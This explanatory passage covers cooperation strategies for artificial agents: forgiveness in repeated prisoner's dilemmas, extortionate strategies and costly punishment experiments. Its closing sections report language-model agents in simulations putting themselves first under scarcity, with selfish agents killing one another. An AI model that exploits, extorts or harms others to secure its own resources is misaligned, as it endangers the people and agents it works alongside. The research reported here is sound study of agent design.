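Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates. After a defection, it cooperates with probability q and otherwise defects. The retaliation cycle then ends the first time either agent forgives, and neither needs to know what caused the cycle.

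The difficulty is choosing q. A partner that helps now pays c and raises its chance of receiving help in the next round from q to 1. In a long match, helping is therefore worthwhile if

b(1 − q) > c, or q < 1 − c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is two thirds. At that value, a partner averages 2 per round whatever it does, so it has no incentive to choose cooperation over defection or the reverse. The limit depends on the payoffs. For the common values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, Boerlijst and colleagues describe a generous tit-for-tat that forgives only one defection in three.

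Even at the limit of q = 2/3, generous tit-for-tat cannot displace exploiters. It loses two thirds of a point per round to an exploiter, which earns 2 points, as much as each of two generous agents earns when they play each other. Sigmund describes a simulation that he and Nowak published in 1992, in which members of a large population started with random chances of cooperating after a cooperation and after a defection, and imitated whoever did best. Strategies close to constant defection took over first. Stricter strategies, close to tit-for-tat, then displaced them, and generous tit-for-tat spread only after that.

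Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner defects twice in a row, so a single error of either kind causes no retaliation. But an exploiter that knows this rule can defect every other round without triggering retaliation. It then averages 2.5 per round, more than it would earn by cooperating, and leaves tit-for-two-tats with 0.5. An exploiter cannot do the same to generous tit-for-tat, because it cannot predict which defections that strategy will forgive.

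### Accepting blame

Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, keeps track of who is at fault. Each agent starts in good standing, loses it by defecting without justification, and regains it by cooperating. Defection is justified only if the agent is in good standing and its partner is not. The strategy cooperates unless defection is justified.

If X defects by mistake in round 3, it falls into bad standing. In round 4, Y defects with justification and X cooperates. X has now made amends, so both cooperate from round 5. The strategy is as good as tit-for-tat at invading a population of exploiters because it gives them nothing after the first round.

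Contrite tit-for-tat fails when a player misperceives a move. If Y wrongly records a defection by X, Y defects in the next round and considers this justified. X sees an unjustified defection and retaliates. Y, still considering itself innocent, retaliates in turn. Boerlijst and colleagues traced this exchange and found the same alternating defections as in ordinary tit-for-tat, with the same average payoff of 1.

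### Changing course after a bad result

Win-stay, lose-shift, which many papers call Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 2 and switches after 0 or −1. It therefore cooperates whenever both agents made the same move in the previous round. When X defects by mistake in round 3, X earns 3 and defects again in round 4, while Y earns −1 and switches to defection. Both earn 0 in round 4, so they switch back to cooperation from round 5. They also return to cooperation after an error of perception, but this takes one round longer.

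Win-stay, lose-shift is too trusting towards exploiters and too harsh towards altruists. Against constant defection it keeps switching, so it helps in every other round and gives the exploiter an average of 1.5. Against an altruistic agent, any mistake that makes it defect brings a payoff of 3, so it keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. If errors are rare, it averages 2.5 and the altruist 0.5. This harshness does help a population of win-stay, lose-shift agents, because it stops altruists from spreading and opening the way for exploiters, as they can among tit-for-tat agents.

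Win-stay, lose-shift needs a larger benefit from cooperation than tit-for-tat does to resist exploiters. Two such agents earn b − c each per round, while an exploiter averages b/2 against one of them, so b must be more than twice c even in an endless match. With b = 3 and c = 1, the continuation probability must be above 1/2, compared with 1/3 for tit-for-tat. Sigmund calculated the long-run average makeup of a population of 100 containing altruists, exploiters and win-stay, lose-shift agents. Win-stay, lose-shift agents made up 90 percent at b = 4c, but exploiters made up 80 percent at b = 2.5c. When he added tit-for-tat as a fourth strategy, the share of win-stay, lose-shift at b = 2.5c rose to 50 percent, because tit-for-tat could displace the exploiters first.

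These results assume that both agents move at once. Sigmund shows that when agents take turns, as they do at the depot, win-stay, lose-shift no longer corrects its errors. After one mistaken refusal, each agent repeats a pattern of two refusals followed by one favour.

### Never forgiving

Grim trigger cooperates until it sees one defection and then defects for the rest of the match. Game theorists use it in proofs because it is the heaviest penalty that an agent can impose by withholding help alone. When errors occur, the first mistake ends cooperation permanently and the long-run average payoff falls to 0. Its severity also brings little benefit, since an agent that always defects earns no less against it than against tit-for-tat.

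The next table shows how each strategy does in a long match between two agents that both use it, and what a constant exploiter would earn against one of them. Losses are the pair's combined shortfall from the 4 points per round they would share by cooperating.

| Strategy | Loss from one error of action | Loss from one error of perception | Exploiter's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2 per round until the next error | 2 per round until the next error | 3 in total |
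| **Tit-for-two-tats** | 2 | 0 | 6 in total |
| **Generous tit-for-tat (q = 2/3)** | 3 on average | 1 on average | 2 per round |
| **Contrite tit-for-tat** | 4 | 2 per round until the next error | 3 in total |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 6 | 6 | 1.5 per round |
| **Grim trigger** | about 4 per round, permanently | about 4 per round, permanently | 3 in total |

Contrite tit-for-tat looks best if agents can see each other's moves reliably, because exploiters gain so little against it. If agents can't see moves reliably, the designer has to choose between a rule that a clever exploiter can learn and take advantage of, and one that gives every exploiter a steady gain.

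### Tournaments with errors

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared three approaches to handling random errors of action: generosity, contrition, and win-stay, lose-shift. It used tournaments, theory and simulations in which successful strategies became more common. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other strategies had not adapted to errors. When they had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without exposing itself to exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

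The first two results probably occur because contrition repairs only an agent's own mistakes. If the partner defects by mistake, a contrite agent retaliates and waits for the partner to accept the retaliation. A partner that has adapted to errors may accept it, but ordinary tit-for-tat will retaliate in turn, and then one of them has to forgive the other to restore cooperation.

Evolutionary simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues also favoured contrition. They started from a population of constant defectors, introduced random mutants and let 0.1 percent of moves go wrong. With a high temptation to defect (T = 5.5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), 79 of 100 runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it. With a low temptation (T = 3.5), 71 did, while 20 ended with win-stay, lose-shift or something similar. The other 9 ended with agents that cooperated only when they were in bad standing,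 which halved the gains from cooperation. None of these runs included errors of perception, so they tested contrition under the conditions that suit it best.

A strategy's rank also depends on the other strategies in the tournament. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments of several types and found none that did well across all settings.

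### Extortion and generosity

Generous tit-for-tat modifies tit-for-tat by sometimes forgiving a defection. An agent could instead sometimes fail to return a favour. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how much control such changes can give. They studied strategies defined by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Some of these, called zero-determinant strategies, fix a linear relation between the two agents' long-run scores, whatever the partner does.

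Two examples follow from the formulas for b = 3 and c = 1:

| | Cooperates after a cooperation | Cooperates after a defection | Relation it enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortionate** | 5 times in 7 | never | its score is twice its partner's |
| **Tit-for-tat** | always | never | the scores are equal |
| **Generous** | always | 2 times in 7 | it falls short of 2 by twice as much as its partner does |

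The extortionate agent's partner does best by cooperating every time. The partner then averages 1.14, while the extortionate agent averages 2.29, more than either would earn from mutual cooperation. If the partner defects to punish the extortion, both earn 0. The generous agent never outscores its partner. Against a constant defector, it loses 0.29 while the defector earns 0.86, but the defector could have earned 2 by cooperating.

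Extortion fails once it becomes common. Two extortionate agents each return only five favours in seven, so cooperation between them dies out and both average 0, while two generous agents average 2. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated 1,000 populations of 100 agents, each starting with an extortionate strategy, at the same payoffs of b = 3 and c = 1. When the agents could adopt any zero-determinant strategy, the populations moved from extortion to generosity. In further simulations that allowed any set of four probabilities, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most durable generous strategies as expected by chance. Extortion prospered only in very small populations. In a population of two, an agent's success depends only on outscoring the other member.

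The generous strategies that lasted forgave fairly few defections. For an agent that always returns favours in a large population, Stewart and Plotkin's condition limits forgiveness to two defections in seven, or about 29 percent. This is much stricter than the two-thirds limit, which only ensures that a partner gains nothing by defecting. The stricter limit also protects against newcomers that exploit generous agents while cooperating fully with one another. It applies when differences in payoff have only a weak effect on which strategies agents copy.

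Extortion can still succeed when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and its microbes. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that its prospects are considerably better there than within one population, where extortion cannot be the final outcome but can help cooperation to emerge. A program that deals with people is also in a separate population from its partners. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when play went on long enough and people knew they were facing a computer.

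### How much to forgive

Raising an agent's chance of forgiving a defection moves it from the reciprocal design towards the altruistic one. At zero the agent plays tit-for-tat, and at 100 percent it always cooperates. The table gives average payoffs per round in a long match. The figures for two agents with the same setting assume mistakes in 1 percent of their moves, and the figures for the exploiter assume no mistakes.

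| Defections forgiven | Each of two such agents earns | A constant exploiter earns | The agent earns from the exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None (tit-for-tat)** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| **10%** | 1.83 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| **29% (2 in 7)** | 1.93 | 0.86 | −0.29 |
| **67% (2 in 3)** | 1.97 | 2.00 | −0.67 |
| **All (altruistic)** | 1.98 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

A little forgiveness provides most of the benefit. Forgiving one defection in ten recovers 85 percent of what tit-for-tat loses to errors, and an exploiter earns only 0.30 per round. Raising the forgiveness rate from 29 to 100 percent adds just 0.05 to what two cooperative agents earn, but more than triples what the exploiter earns. Once the agent forgives more than two thirds of defections, a partner earns more by exploiting it than by cooperating.

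Agents need to forgive more when errors are more frequent. If 10 percent of moves go wrong, two agents that forgive 10 percent of defections average a payoff of 1.29, compared with 1.80 for two altruistic agents. Forgiving 29 percent raises the average to 1.53, and forgiving two thirds raises it to 1.73. If agents often misfire or misread each other and the designer cannot reduce these errors, the designer must accept either more lost cooperation or more exploitation.

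## Costly punishment and how it escalates

Tit-for-tat and its variants respond to a defector by withholding help, which saves the agent the resources it would have spent helping. In costly punishment, the agent spends a fee to impose a fine on the defector, and the fine is usually larger than the fee. At the depot, X could withhold help by leaving Y's packet behind, or it could punish Y by burning fuel to block Y's road.

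Withholding help hurts only the defector when there are two agents, but in a larger group it also hurts agents that did nothing wrong. Most research on punishment therefore uses a group game.

### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each member of a group receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common project. The project multiplies the contributions and shares the return equally among all members, including free riders, who contribute nothing. In a common version, each of four members receives 20 tokens, and every token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each member. The group therefore receives 1.6 tokens for every token contributed, but the contributor gets back only 0.4.

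| Members contributing all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Four** | 32 | – |
| **Three** | 24 | 44 |
| **Two** | 16 | 36 |
| **None** | – | 20 |

Suppose that A, B and C contribute everything and D contributes nothing. If A responds by keeping its own tokens in the next round, B, C and D each lose 8, and B and C may then stop contributing too. A can instead pay 5 to fine D 15, which doesn't reduce what B and C earn. D then finishes the round with 29, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing.

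If D contributes in the next round because of the fine, A, B and C each gain 8. A has paid 5 for this, while B and C have paid nothing. The fine is therefore altruistic towards B and C, even though A is reciprocating towards D. If A leaves the group before the next round, it gains nothing from the fee. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) used the term "altruistic punishment" for paying to punish defectors without gaining from it.

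Punishment therefore creates a free-rider problem of its own. B and C contribute to the project but leave the punishing to A, which makes them second-order free riders. If every contributor leaves the punishing to others, nobody fines D.

### Fines and contributions

In Fehr and Gächter's (1999) *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, 112 students played a public goods game in groups of four. Each student played ten rounds with fines and ten without. Some groups stayed together ("partners"), and others changed at random after every round ("strangers"). In the rounds with fines, students saw what each member had contributed and could then assign points to one another, though the instructions never mentioned punishment. Each point cut the target's income from that round by 10 percent. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and the price per point rose, so that giving the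 same person ten points cost 30 tokens in total.

If everybody cares only about money and expects the same of others, nobody pays for a fine, so the threat is empty and nobody contributes. The students behaved very differently:

| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| **Strangers, all rounds** | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| **Strangers, last round** | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| **Partners, all rounds** | 7.5 | 17.0 |
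| **Partners, last round** | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped in the first round in which fines were possible, before anyone had paid one. Students received more punishment points the further their contributions fell below the others' average. A partner who contributed at least 14 tokens less than that average received 6.8 points and lost about two thirds of that round's income. Students who contributed more than average also received some points, but far fewer.

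Punishment can raise contributions without raising earnings, because the punisher's fee and the target's fine both destroy tokens. The increase in contributions among strangers was worth about 4.7 tokens per person per round. Each punishment point cost the target about 2.7 tokens and the punisher at least 1, so an average of 1.3 points per person per round would have cancelled the gain.

### What punishers earn

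Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, noted that in most earlier experiments punishment had either reduced the average payoff or left it about the same. They had 104 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2 or 3, depending on the version. Defecting transferred 1 unit from the partner to the defector. In half of the sessions, students could also punish, which cost them 1 unit and their partner 4.

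The option to punish raised cooperation from 21 to 52 percent of decisions in the first version and from 43 to 60 percent in the second, but average payoffs did not change significantly in either. Students who punished more earned less, and the five highest earners in the first version never punished. Successful players usually responded to defection by defecting, as tit-for-tat does.

One match shows how the losses built up:

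| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player** | cooperate | punish | punish | punish | defect | defect | −20 |
| **Second player** | defect | defect | punish | punish | punish | punish | −14 |

If both players had defected throughout, each would have finished with 0. The second player also kept punishing for two rounds after the first had stopped.

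Dreber and colleagues found that students who were more likely to punish immediately after a partner's defection earned less, which suggests that punishers' low earnings were not only due to meeting more defectors. The students chose their own strategies, however, so the comparison cannot prove that punishing caused the low earnings. The matches also lasted nine rounds at most, and Dreber and colleagues accept that punishment might pay in longer ones.

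Their result applies best to pairs, where an agent can already withhold help from a defector without harming anyone else. In a group, withholding help can also harm cooperators, while a fine can target only the defector.

### Revenge for punishment

Students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment learned how many points they had received but not who had assigned them, so they could not take revenge on a particular person. In Nikiforakis's *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), participants played the same game, but after the fines they learned who had punished them and could pay to fine those people back.

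Among strangers, participants retaliated after about a quarter of the 136 punishments. Just over half of these retaliations matched the number of points received, and 13 percent exceeded it. Contributions in the last round averaged 3.1 tokens, close to the 1.8 in rounds without punishment. In a control session where nobody could retaliate, the last-round average was 9.3. The samples were small, with 12 people in each session.

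Most punishments therefore went unanswered, and few replies were harsher than the punishment that prompted them. The threat of revenge did damage by discouraging punishment. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reports that cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down and groups earned less than they did without punishment. The design allowed only one reply per round, so the results probably understate the harm from a longer feud.

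A designer can prevent revenge by hiding who imposed a fine, as Fehr and Gächter did, or by letting only one authority impose fines. If agents must be able to see who fined them and respond, they can accept punishment they deserve, as contrite tit-for-tat does, provided punisher and punished agree on who was at fault.

### Misjudged harm

Two agents can also escalate a conflict when neither wants revenge. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers through motorised levers. People returned more force than they had felt, so the force grew as the exchange went on, and both sides in such a fight can honestly report that the other hit harder. The researchers attribute the escalation to how the brain processes force.

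Software has no fingers, but it can make the same kind of error if it underestimates the harm it causes or overestimates the harm it suffers. Suppose X fines Y 1 token by mistake. Both agents then try to return exactly what they received, but each reply comes out 20 percent too strong. After n replies, the fine is 1.2ⁿ tokens, so it doubles about every four replies. Aiming for less than an equal reply changes the outcome:

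| Share of the last fine each agent aims to return | Fine after 5 replies | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All of it** | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38.3 |
| **80 percent** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **Half** | 0.08 | 0.006 | almost 0 |

Aiming for 80 percent works because 0.8 × 1.2 is 0.96, so each fine is slightly smaller than the one before. If only X makes this correction, the fines still grow by about 15 percent every two replies. X can stop the growth alone if it aims to return less than about 69 percent of each fine, since it then offsets Y's error as well as its own.

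A cap on fines limits the damage each one does but may not end the exchange. With a maximum fine of 3 tokens, the two agents reach the cap on the seventh reply and then keep fining each other 3 tokens until one of them does not retaliate.

A smoother kind of cap appears in Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, which models reciprocity between organisations that both cooperate and compete. If a partner's behaviour departs from expectation by x, the basic response is

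response = tanh(κx)

where κ sets the agent's sensitivity. The function is roughly proportional for small departures and levels off at 1 for large ones. Pant and Yu tested their model with 15,625 combinations of settings. Responses stayed bounded in all of them, as the formula guarantees, and the model met its standard for forgiveness in 88 percent.

Whether a quarrel between two such agents ends depends on their sensitivity, κ. Suppose each agent's response becomes the departure that the other reacts to next. If κ is 0.8, each response is weaker than the last and the quarrel dies out. If κ is 1.2, even a tiny provocation grows until both agents are retaliating at about 66 percent of the maximum, and they stay there. The cap keeps retaliation from growing without limit, but the agents return to peace only if κ is 1 or less. Pant and Yu's full model also weakens responses when trust is low,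 which can calm the quarrel too.

### Rules that escalate by design

Some strategies escalate their penalties by design. Gradual, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, answers its partner's first defection with one defection, the second with two and the nth with n. After each penalty, it cooperates twice to make peace. Although its penalties escalate, they only withhold help and don't involve costly punishment.

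Suppose the partner otherwise cooperates, even while Gradual is penalising it. With b = 3 and c = 1, the partner gains 1 point by defecting and then loses 3 in each round of the penalty. The table compares the result with uninterrupted cooperation:

| Partner's defection | Length of penalty | Change in partner's total | Change in Gradual's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1st** | 1 round | −2 | −2 |
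| **2nd** | 2 rounds | −5 | −1 |
| **3rd** | 3 rounds | −8 | 0 |
| **10th** | 10 rounds | −29 | +7 |

As with tit-for-tat, one round of retaliation is enough to deter a partner that expects to keep playing, so Gradual's longer penalties mainly help against persistent exploiters. An exploiter can still defect during the two cooperative rounds that follow each penalty, but it has to wait longer each time for the next two.

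The same rule harshly punishes a partner that makes occasional mistakes over a long relationship. If 1 percent of the partner's moves are mistakes, it will make about ten in 1,000 rounds, and Gradual will answer the tenth with ten defections. From the fourth mistake onwards, Gradual earns more over the mistake and the punishment that follows than it would have earned from cooperation.

The two peaceful moves matter when both agents use Gradual. If X defects by mistake in round 3, Y defects in round 4 and X retaliates in round 5, when Y has already begun its two peaceful moves. If Y finishes them and does not punish that retaliation, both agents cooperate again from round 6. Without those moves, they would fall into the same alternating retaliation as two tit-for-tat agents.

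A designer can keep early penalties mild and avoid extreme later ones by capping n or having the agent forget old offences. With a cap of three rounds, the partner would lose 8 points for its tenth mistake instead of 29. Pant and Yu's model compares a partner's behaviour with its average over a limited number of recent rounds, so old offences stop counting. A partner that errs once every hundred rounds would then always get the penalty for a first offence.

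### Penalties proportional to the offence

A fine that depends on the original offence, rather than on the last fine, cannot set off a spiral of ever larger replies. Hetzer and Sornette (2009), in *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment*, gave simulated agents a rule of this kind for the public goods game. An agent that contributes more than another member spends

k × (own contribution − the other's contribution)

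on punishing that member, and every token spent takes three away. Agents never punish anyone who contributed more than they did. The simulation used the same one-to-three ratio as Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, where people behaved roughly as if k were 0.2.

At that value, one punisher is just enough to remove the temptation to free ride, because a member saves 0.6 tokens for each token it withholds and one full contributor then fines it 0.6. Three punishers fine it 1.8 per token withheld, three times as much as necessary. If D contributes nothing while A, B and C contribute everything, the three contributors spend 4 tokens each to fine D a total of 36. They finish with 20 each and D with 8, which leaves the group poorer than if nobody had contributed or punished. Penalties that are proportional for each punisher can therefore be excessive in total, so a cap on the total would help.

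Hetzer and Sornette studied which preferences could make costly punishment evolve. Their simulated populations began with no cooperation and no punishment. Agents that ran out of resources died, and new agents inherited slightly altered traits from the survivors. Punishment reached the level seen in people when agents objected to earning no more than others despite contributing at least as much. The agents did not object when the unfairness favoured them, so Hetzer and Sornette describe the preference as selfish. Their model leaves out the punishment of generous members, which occurred in the human experiments.

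### Agents that learn to punish

Unlike agents that punish according to a fixed formula, reinforcement learners have to find out whom to punish by trial and error, adjusting their behaviour according to the rewards they receive. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, trained groups of five such learners on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a member of another pair (third-party punishment) or both, depending on the experiment. Every agent also had a public reputation, which rose when it cooperated or punished a defector and fell when it defected or punished a cooperator. In some experiments, agents used these reputations to choose partners.

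Punishing cost an agent 10 and took only 3 from the target, but an agent that punished a defector received a payment. When the payment was 7, punishing a defector still cost 3 overall, and no group learned to punish or to cooperate. A better reputation did not make up for this loss, even when agents could choose their partners. When the payment was 12, punishing a defector earned a profit of 2, and every group learned to cooperate.

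The larger payment made punishment profitable rather than altruistic, which solved the second-order free-rider problem. The money came from the environment, because the fine of 3 could not cover a payment of 12. A designer copying this result would have to fund the payments and decide which punishments deserve one.

The agents also went through a harmful period of antisocial punishment, or punishing those who cooperate. Each experiment lasted 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. Under direct punishment, agents often punished cooperators during roughly the first 150 episodes, which discouraged cooperation. They then learned that punishment benefited them only when they punished defectors, and cooperation rose rapidly at around episode 350. Once few defectors were left, punishing brought little benefit, and the agents mostly stopped.

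Third-party punishment produced more cooperation, but agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. They may have learned to cooperate so quickly that they saw too few defectors to learn whom to punish. Groups with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most and earned the least, because each interaction gave agents two chances to impose a costly penalty. Groups with direct punishment alone cooperated slightly less but earned much more.

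These agents could not take deliberate revenge because, when deciding whether to punish, they saw only whether the players had cooperated or defected, not who had punished whom. The experiment therefore shows learners punishing the wrong agents, but it does not test whether they would retaliate when punished.

### Punishment by language-model agents

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Dissanayake, De Silva et al., 2025) tested punishment among agents run by Llama-3.3-70B, a large language model. The agents faced the diner's dilemma, in which a group agrees to split a restaurant bill equally and each diner chooses a cheap or an expensive meal. Ordering the expensive meal is free riding, because the others pay for most of it.

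Each of the eight agents received one of four strategies in its prompt. "Easy-going cooperators" ordered the cheap meal and never punished. "Cooperator-punishers" ordered the cheap meal and scolded anyone who didn't. "Moralists" did the same and also punished those who failed to punish. "Reluctant cooperators" ordered the expensive meal until somebody punished them, and then cooperated permanently. Scolding lowered the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3 or 6, except in runs where the prompt didn't specify any losses.

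After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of another agent and could copy the other's strategy. If the other agent was ahead by 3, the chance of copying was 95 percent. The following strategies were dominant after ten meals:

| Reluctant cooperators at the start | No costs stated | Target loses 3 | Target loses 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 of 8** | Cooperator-punishers | Moralists | Moralists |
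| **3 of 8** | Reluctant cooperators | Cooperator-punishers | Moralists |

Reluctant cooperators disappeared whenever the prompt specified the cost of punishment. But each cell comes from a single run, and the outcome depended partly on chance. Once nobody ordered the expensive meal, moralists and cooperator-punishers earned the same, so neither had an advantage.

The model followed its assigned strategy every time, so Dissanayake and colleagues show that a language model can carry out a punishment rule, but not that it would choose to punish without one. Their strategies also made punishment unusually effective, because one scolding stopped an agent from free riding for as long as the agent kept the same strategy. No strategy told an agent to retaliate against an agent that punished it, so the runs could not produce a feud.

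The ultimatum game tests whether a model will punish when its prompt leaves the choice open. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) ran the game with 17 open models of 1 to 20 billion parameters. The proposer could divide €40 equally or keep €32 and offer €8. Rejecting the unfair offer was costly punishment because the responder gave up €8 to deprive the proposer of €32, the same one-to-four ratio that Dreber and colleagues used.

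Prompts gave the models one of five personalities, from fair and cooperative to ruthlessly selfish. The share of proposals that were fair fell from 91 percent with the least selfish personality to 17 percent with the most selfish. As responders, however, the models accepted about 80 percent of unfair offers whatever their personality.

People accepted 81 percent of offers in the study that Ferraz and colleagues used for comparison, so the models were not unusually tolerant on average. The models' acceptance did not change with personality as people's did, although the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the human effect. The pooled figure also hides considerable differences between models. Each game ended with the responder's decision, so a proposer could not retaliate after a rejection.

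The personality prompts changed how responders talked about fairness when justifying their decisions, but the decisions stayed much the same across levels of selfishness. A designer who wants an agent to punish more or less readily therefore has to check what it does, because its assigned personality and its stated reasons can both be misleading.

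## Scarcity and the turn to self-preservation

In the games described so far, an agent that loses points can earn them back later. But an agent that runs on a battery, a budget or a tank of fuel stops for good when its reserve reaches zero, so it may not last long enough for another agent to return a favour.

Suppose X starts with a reserve of 10. In each round it earns 2, spends 1 on upkeep and can then give 3 to Y, which never gives anything back:

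| X's reserve after round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruistic** | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Reciprocal (tit-for-tat)** | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

The altruistic agent dies after five rounds. The reciprocal agent stops after one unreturned gift and makes up its loss by round 3. A more forgiving reciprocal agent would come closer to dying, because four unreturned gifts would leave it with a reserve of 2 and a fifth would kill it. Even if Y honestly meant to repay everything in round 6, the altruistic agent would already be dead.

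Scarcity can also make reciprocal help either less or more worthwhile. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping a tit-for-tat partner is worthwhile only if the continuation probability w is above 1/3. If X and Y each have an independent 50 percent chance of surviving until the next round, both survive with probability only 1/4, so an agent that helps only to get help later will stop. But 3 units of fuel may be worth far more to a partner that is about to run out, and a gift that keeps the partner alive also raises w.

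### Reserve limits

A designer can protect an altruistic agent with a reserve limit, a rule that stops it from giving when its reserve is low. Suppose X gives only if it would have at least 4 left. It gives in rounds 1, 2 and 3, waits until it can give again without dropping below 4, and from then on gives every third round. Because it survives, X makes 12 gifts over 30 rounds, while the altruistic agent with no limit makes 5 before it dies.

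X is still altruistic, because its help depends on its own reserve and not on how Y behaves, so Y can keep taking everything X can spare. The limit only determines how long X could last if its income stopped. With a reserve of 4 and upkeep of 1, X could last four rounds.

Reserve limits can disrupt cooperation between reciprocal agents. If agent X refuses a favour because it is low on fuel, a tit-for-tat agent Y that cannot see X's fuel level will treat the refusal as a defection and withhold help when X most needs it. Y could excuse refusals from agents below their limit, much as contrite tit-for-tat excuses justified defections. But an exploiter could then pretend to be low on fuel, so Y would need a way to check other agents' reserves.

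A reserve limit is a rule that someone chose and can inspect or change. Language-model agents may put themselves first when supplies run short even if they have no such rule. Designers can discover this only by watching the agents, and the cause is much harder to establish.

### Four moral types in a hunter-gatherer society

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, gave language-model agents different morals and tested which ones survived. Each run began with eight agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer society, two of each type:

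| Type | Cares about | Conduct towards others |
|---|---|---|
| **Universal** | Everyone, including agents that have harmed it | Never robs or fights, but may stop collaborating with an exploiter |
| **Reciprocal** | Its family, and outsiders who also care about others | Helps universal and reciprocal agents, and may harm the rest |
| **Kin-focused** | Relatives only | May rob or kill anyone else for its family's benefit |
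| **Selfish** | Itself | Has as many children as it can and never helps them |

The universal type is the closest to an altruistic agent, but it is not strictly altruistic because it can withdraw cooperation from agents that exploit it.

Each agent had up to 40 health points and died if its health reached zero. It could safely gather up to three plants at a time, worth 3 points each, but plants took 20 steps to grow back once used up. An animal was worth about 13 points. An agent lost 1 point each time it tried to hunt one, and another 4 if the attempt failed. Four agents hunting together had about a 90 percent chance of killing the animal in one round, but whoever struck the final blow received all the meat and decided whether to share it. Each of the four hunters gained about 2 points if they split the meat equally, but if the killer kept everything, it gained 12 and the others lost 1 each.

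An agent lost 10 points when it had a child. The child inherited its parent's moral type and started with only 3 points, so it usually needed food from others. Runs lasted 80 steps, much longer than any agent could live, so a type could survive to the end only if its agents had children.

Zhou and colleagues compared four settings. In the baseline, food was plentiful, agents could see one another's moral types, and they had two rounds to talk and share before each round of hunting, gathering or reproduction. The other settings reduced the food supply, removed one of the two social rounds or hid the moral types. The table shows how many runs ended with at least one member of each type still alive:

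| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **Scarce food** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **One social round** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Hidden moral types** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents did best in the baseline. They benefited from the universal agents' help and spent their own surplus on their children, until their families were large enough to live by cooperating among themselves. When food was scarce, no kin-focused family lasted. Reciprocal agents then survived most often, because they shared fairly within their coalitions and kept free riders out. Selfish agents sometimes killed one another, reasoning that another selfish agent would never help them and so was only a competitor.

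Agents could also fail by relying too much on help. Zhou and colleagues observed some that gave away what they had, expecting support later, but the others had made the same assumption and had nothing to spare. One kin-focused parent kept giving health to its offspring until it could no longer recover. Requiring agents to keep a minimum reserve might have prevented both failures.

### The cost of judging others

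Universal agents survived in all four runs with hidden moral types. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to universal agents helping others without first judging them. A reciprocal agent has to work out who deserves its help, which uses up part of a short life and can go wrong. In these runs, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Universal agents also did nothing that looked hostile, so others quickly recognised them as cooperators.

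The donation game shows how large the mistakes must be for this to matter. Suppose a share s of partners are cooperators and the rest exploiters. An altruistic agent earns 2 from each cooperator and loses 1 to each exploiter, for an average of 3s − 1. A reciprocal agent that spots every exploiter but wrongly rejects a share m of the cooperators averages 2s(1 − m). The altruistic agent does better if

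s > 1 / (1 + 2m)

The altruistic agent cannot do better than a reciprocal agent that never makes mistakes. If the reciprocal agent mistakenly rejects a quarter of the cooperators, the altruistic agent does better once more than two thirds of partners are cooperators. Universal agents in the simulation could do well with fewer cooperators because they could abandon an exploiter.

Zhou and colleagues also cite the setting with one social round as evidence of this drawback, but reciprocal agents survived three runs there and universal agents only two. The remaining evidence is the four runs with hidden types, all of which universal agents survived. They survived half of the baseline runs, and at that rate they would survive all four by chance one time in sixteen. The idea is plausible, but four runs are too few to establish it.

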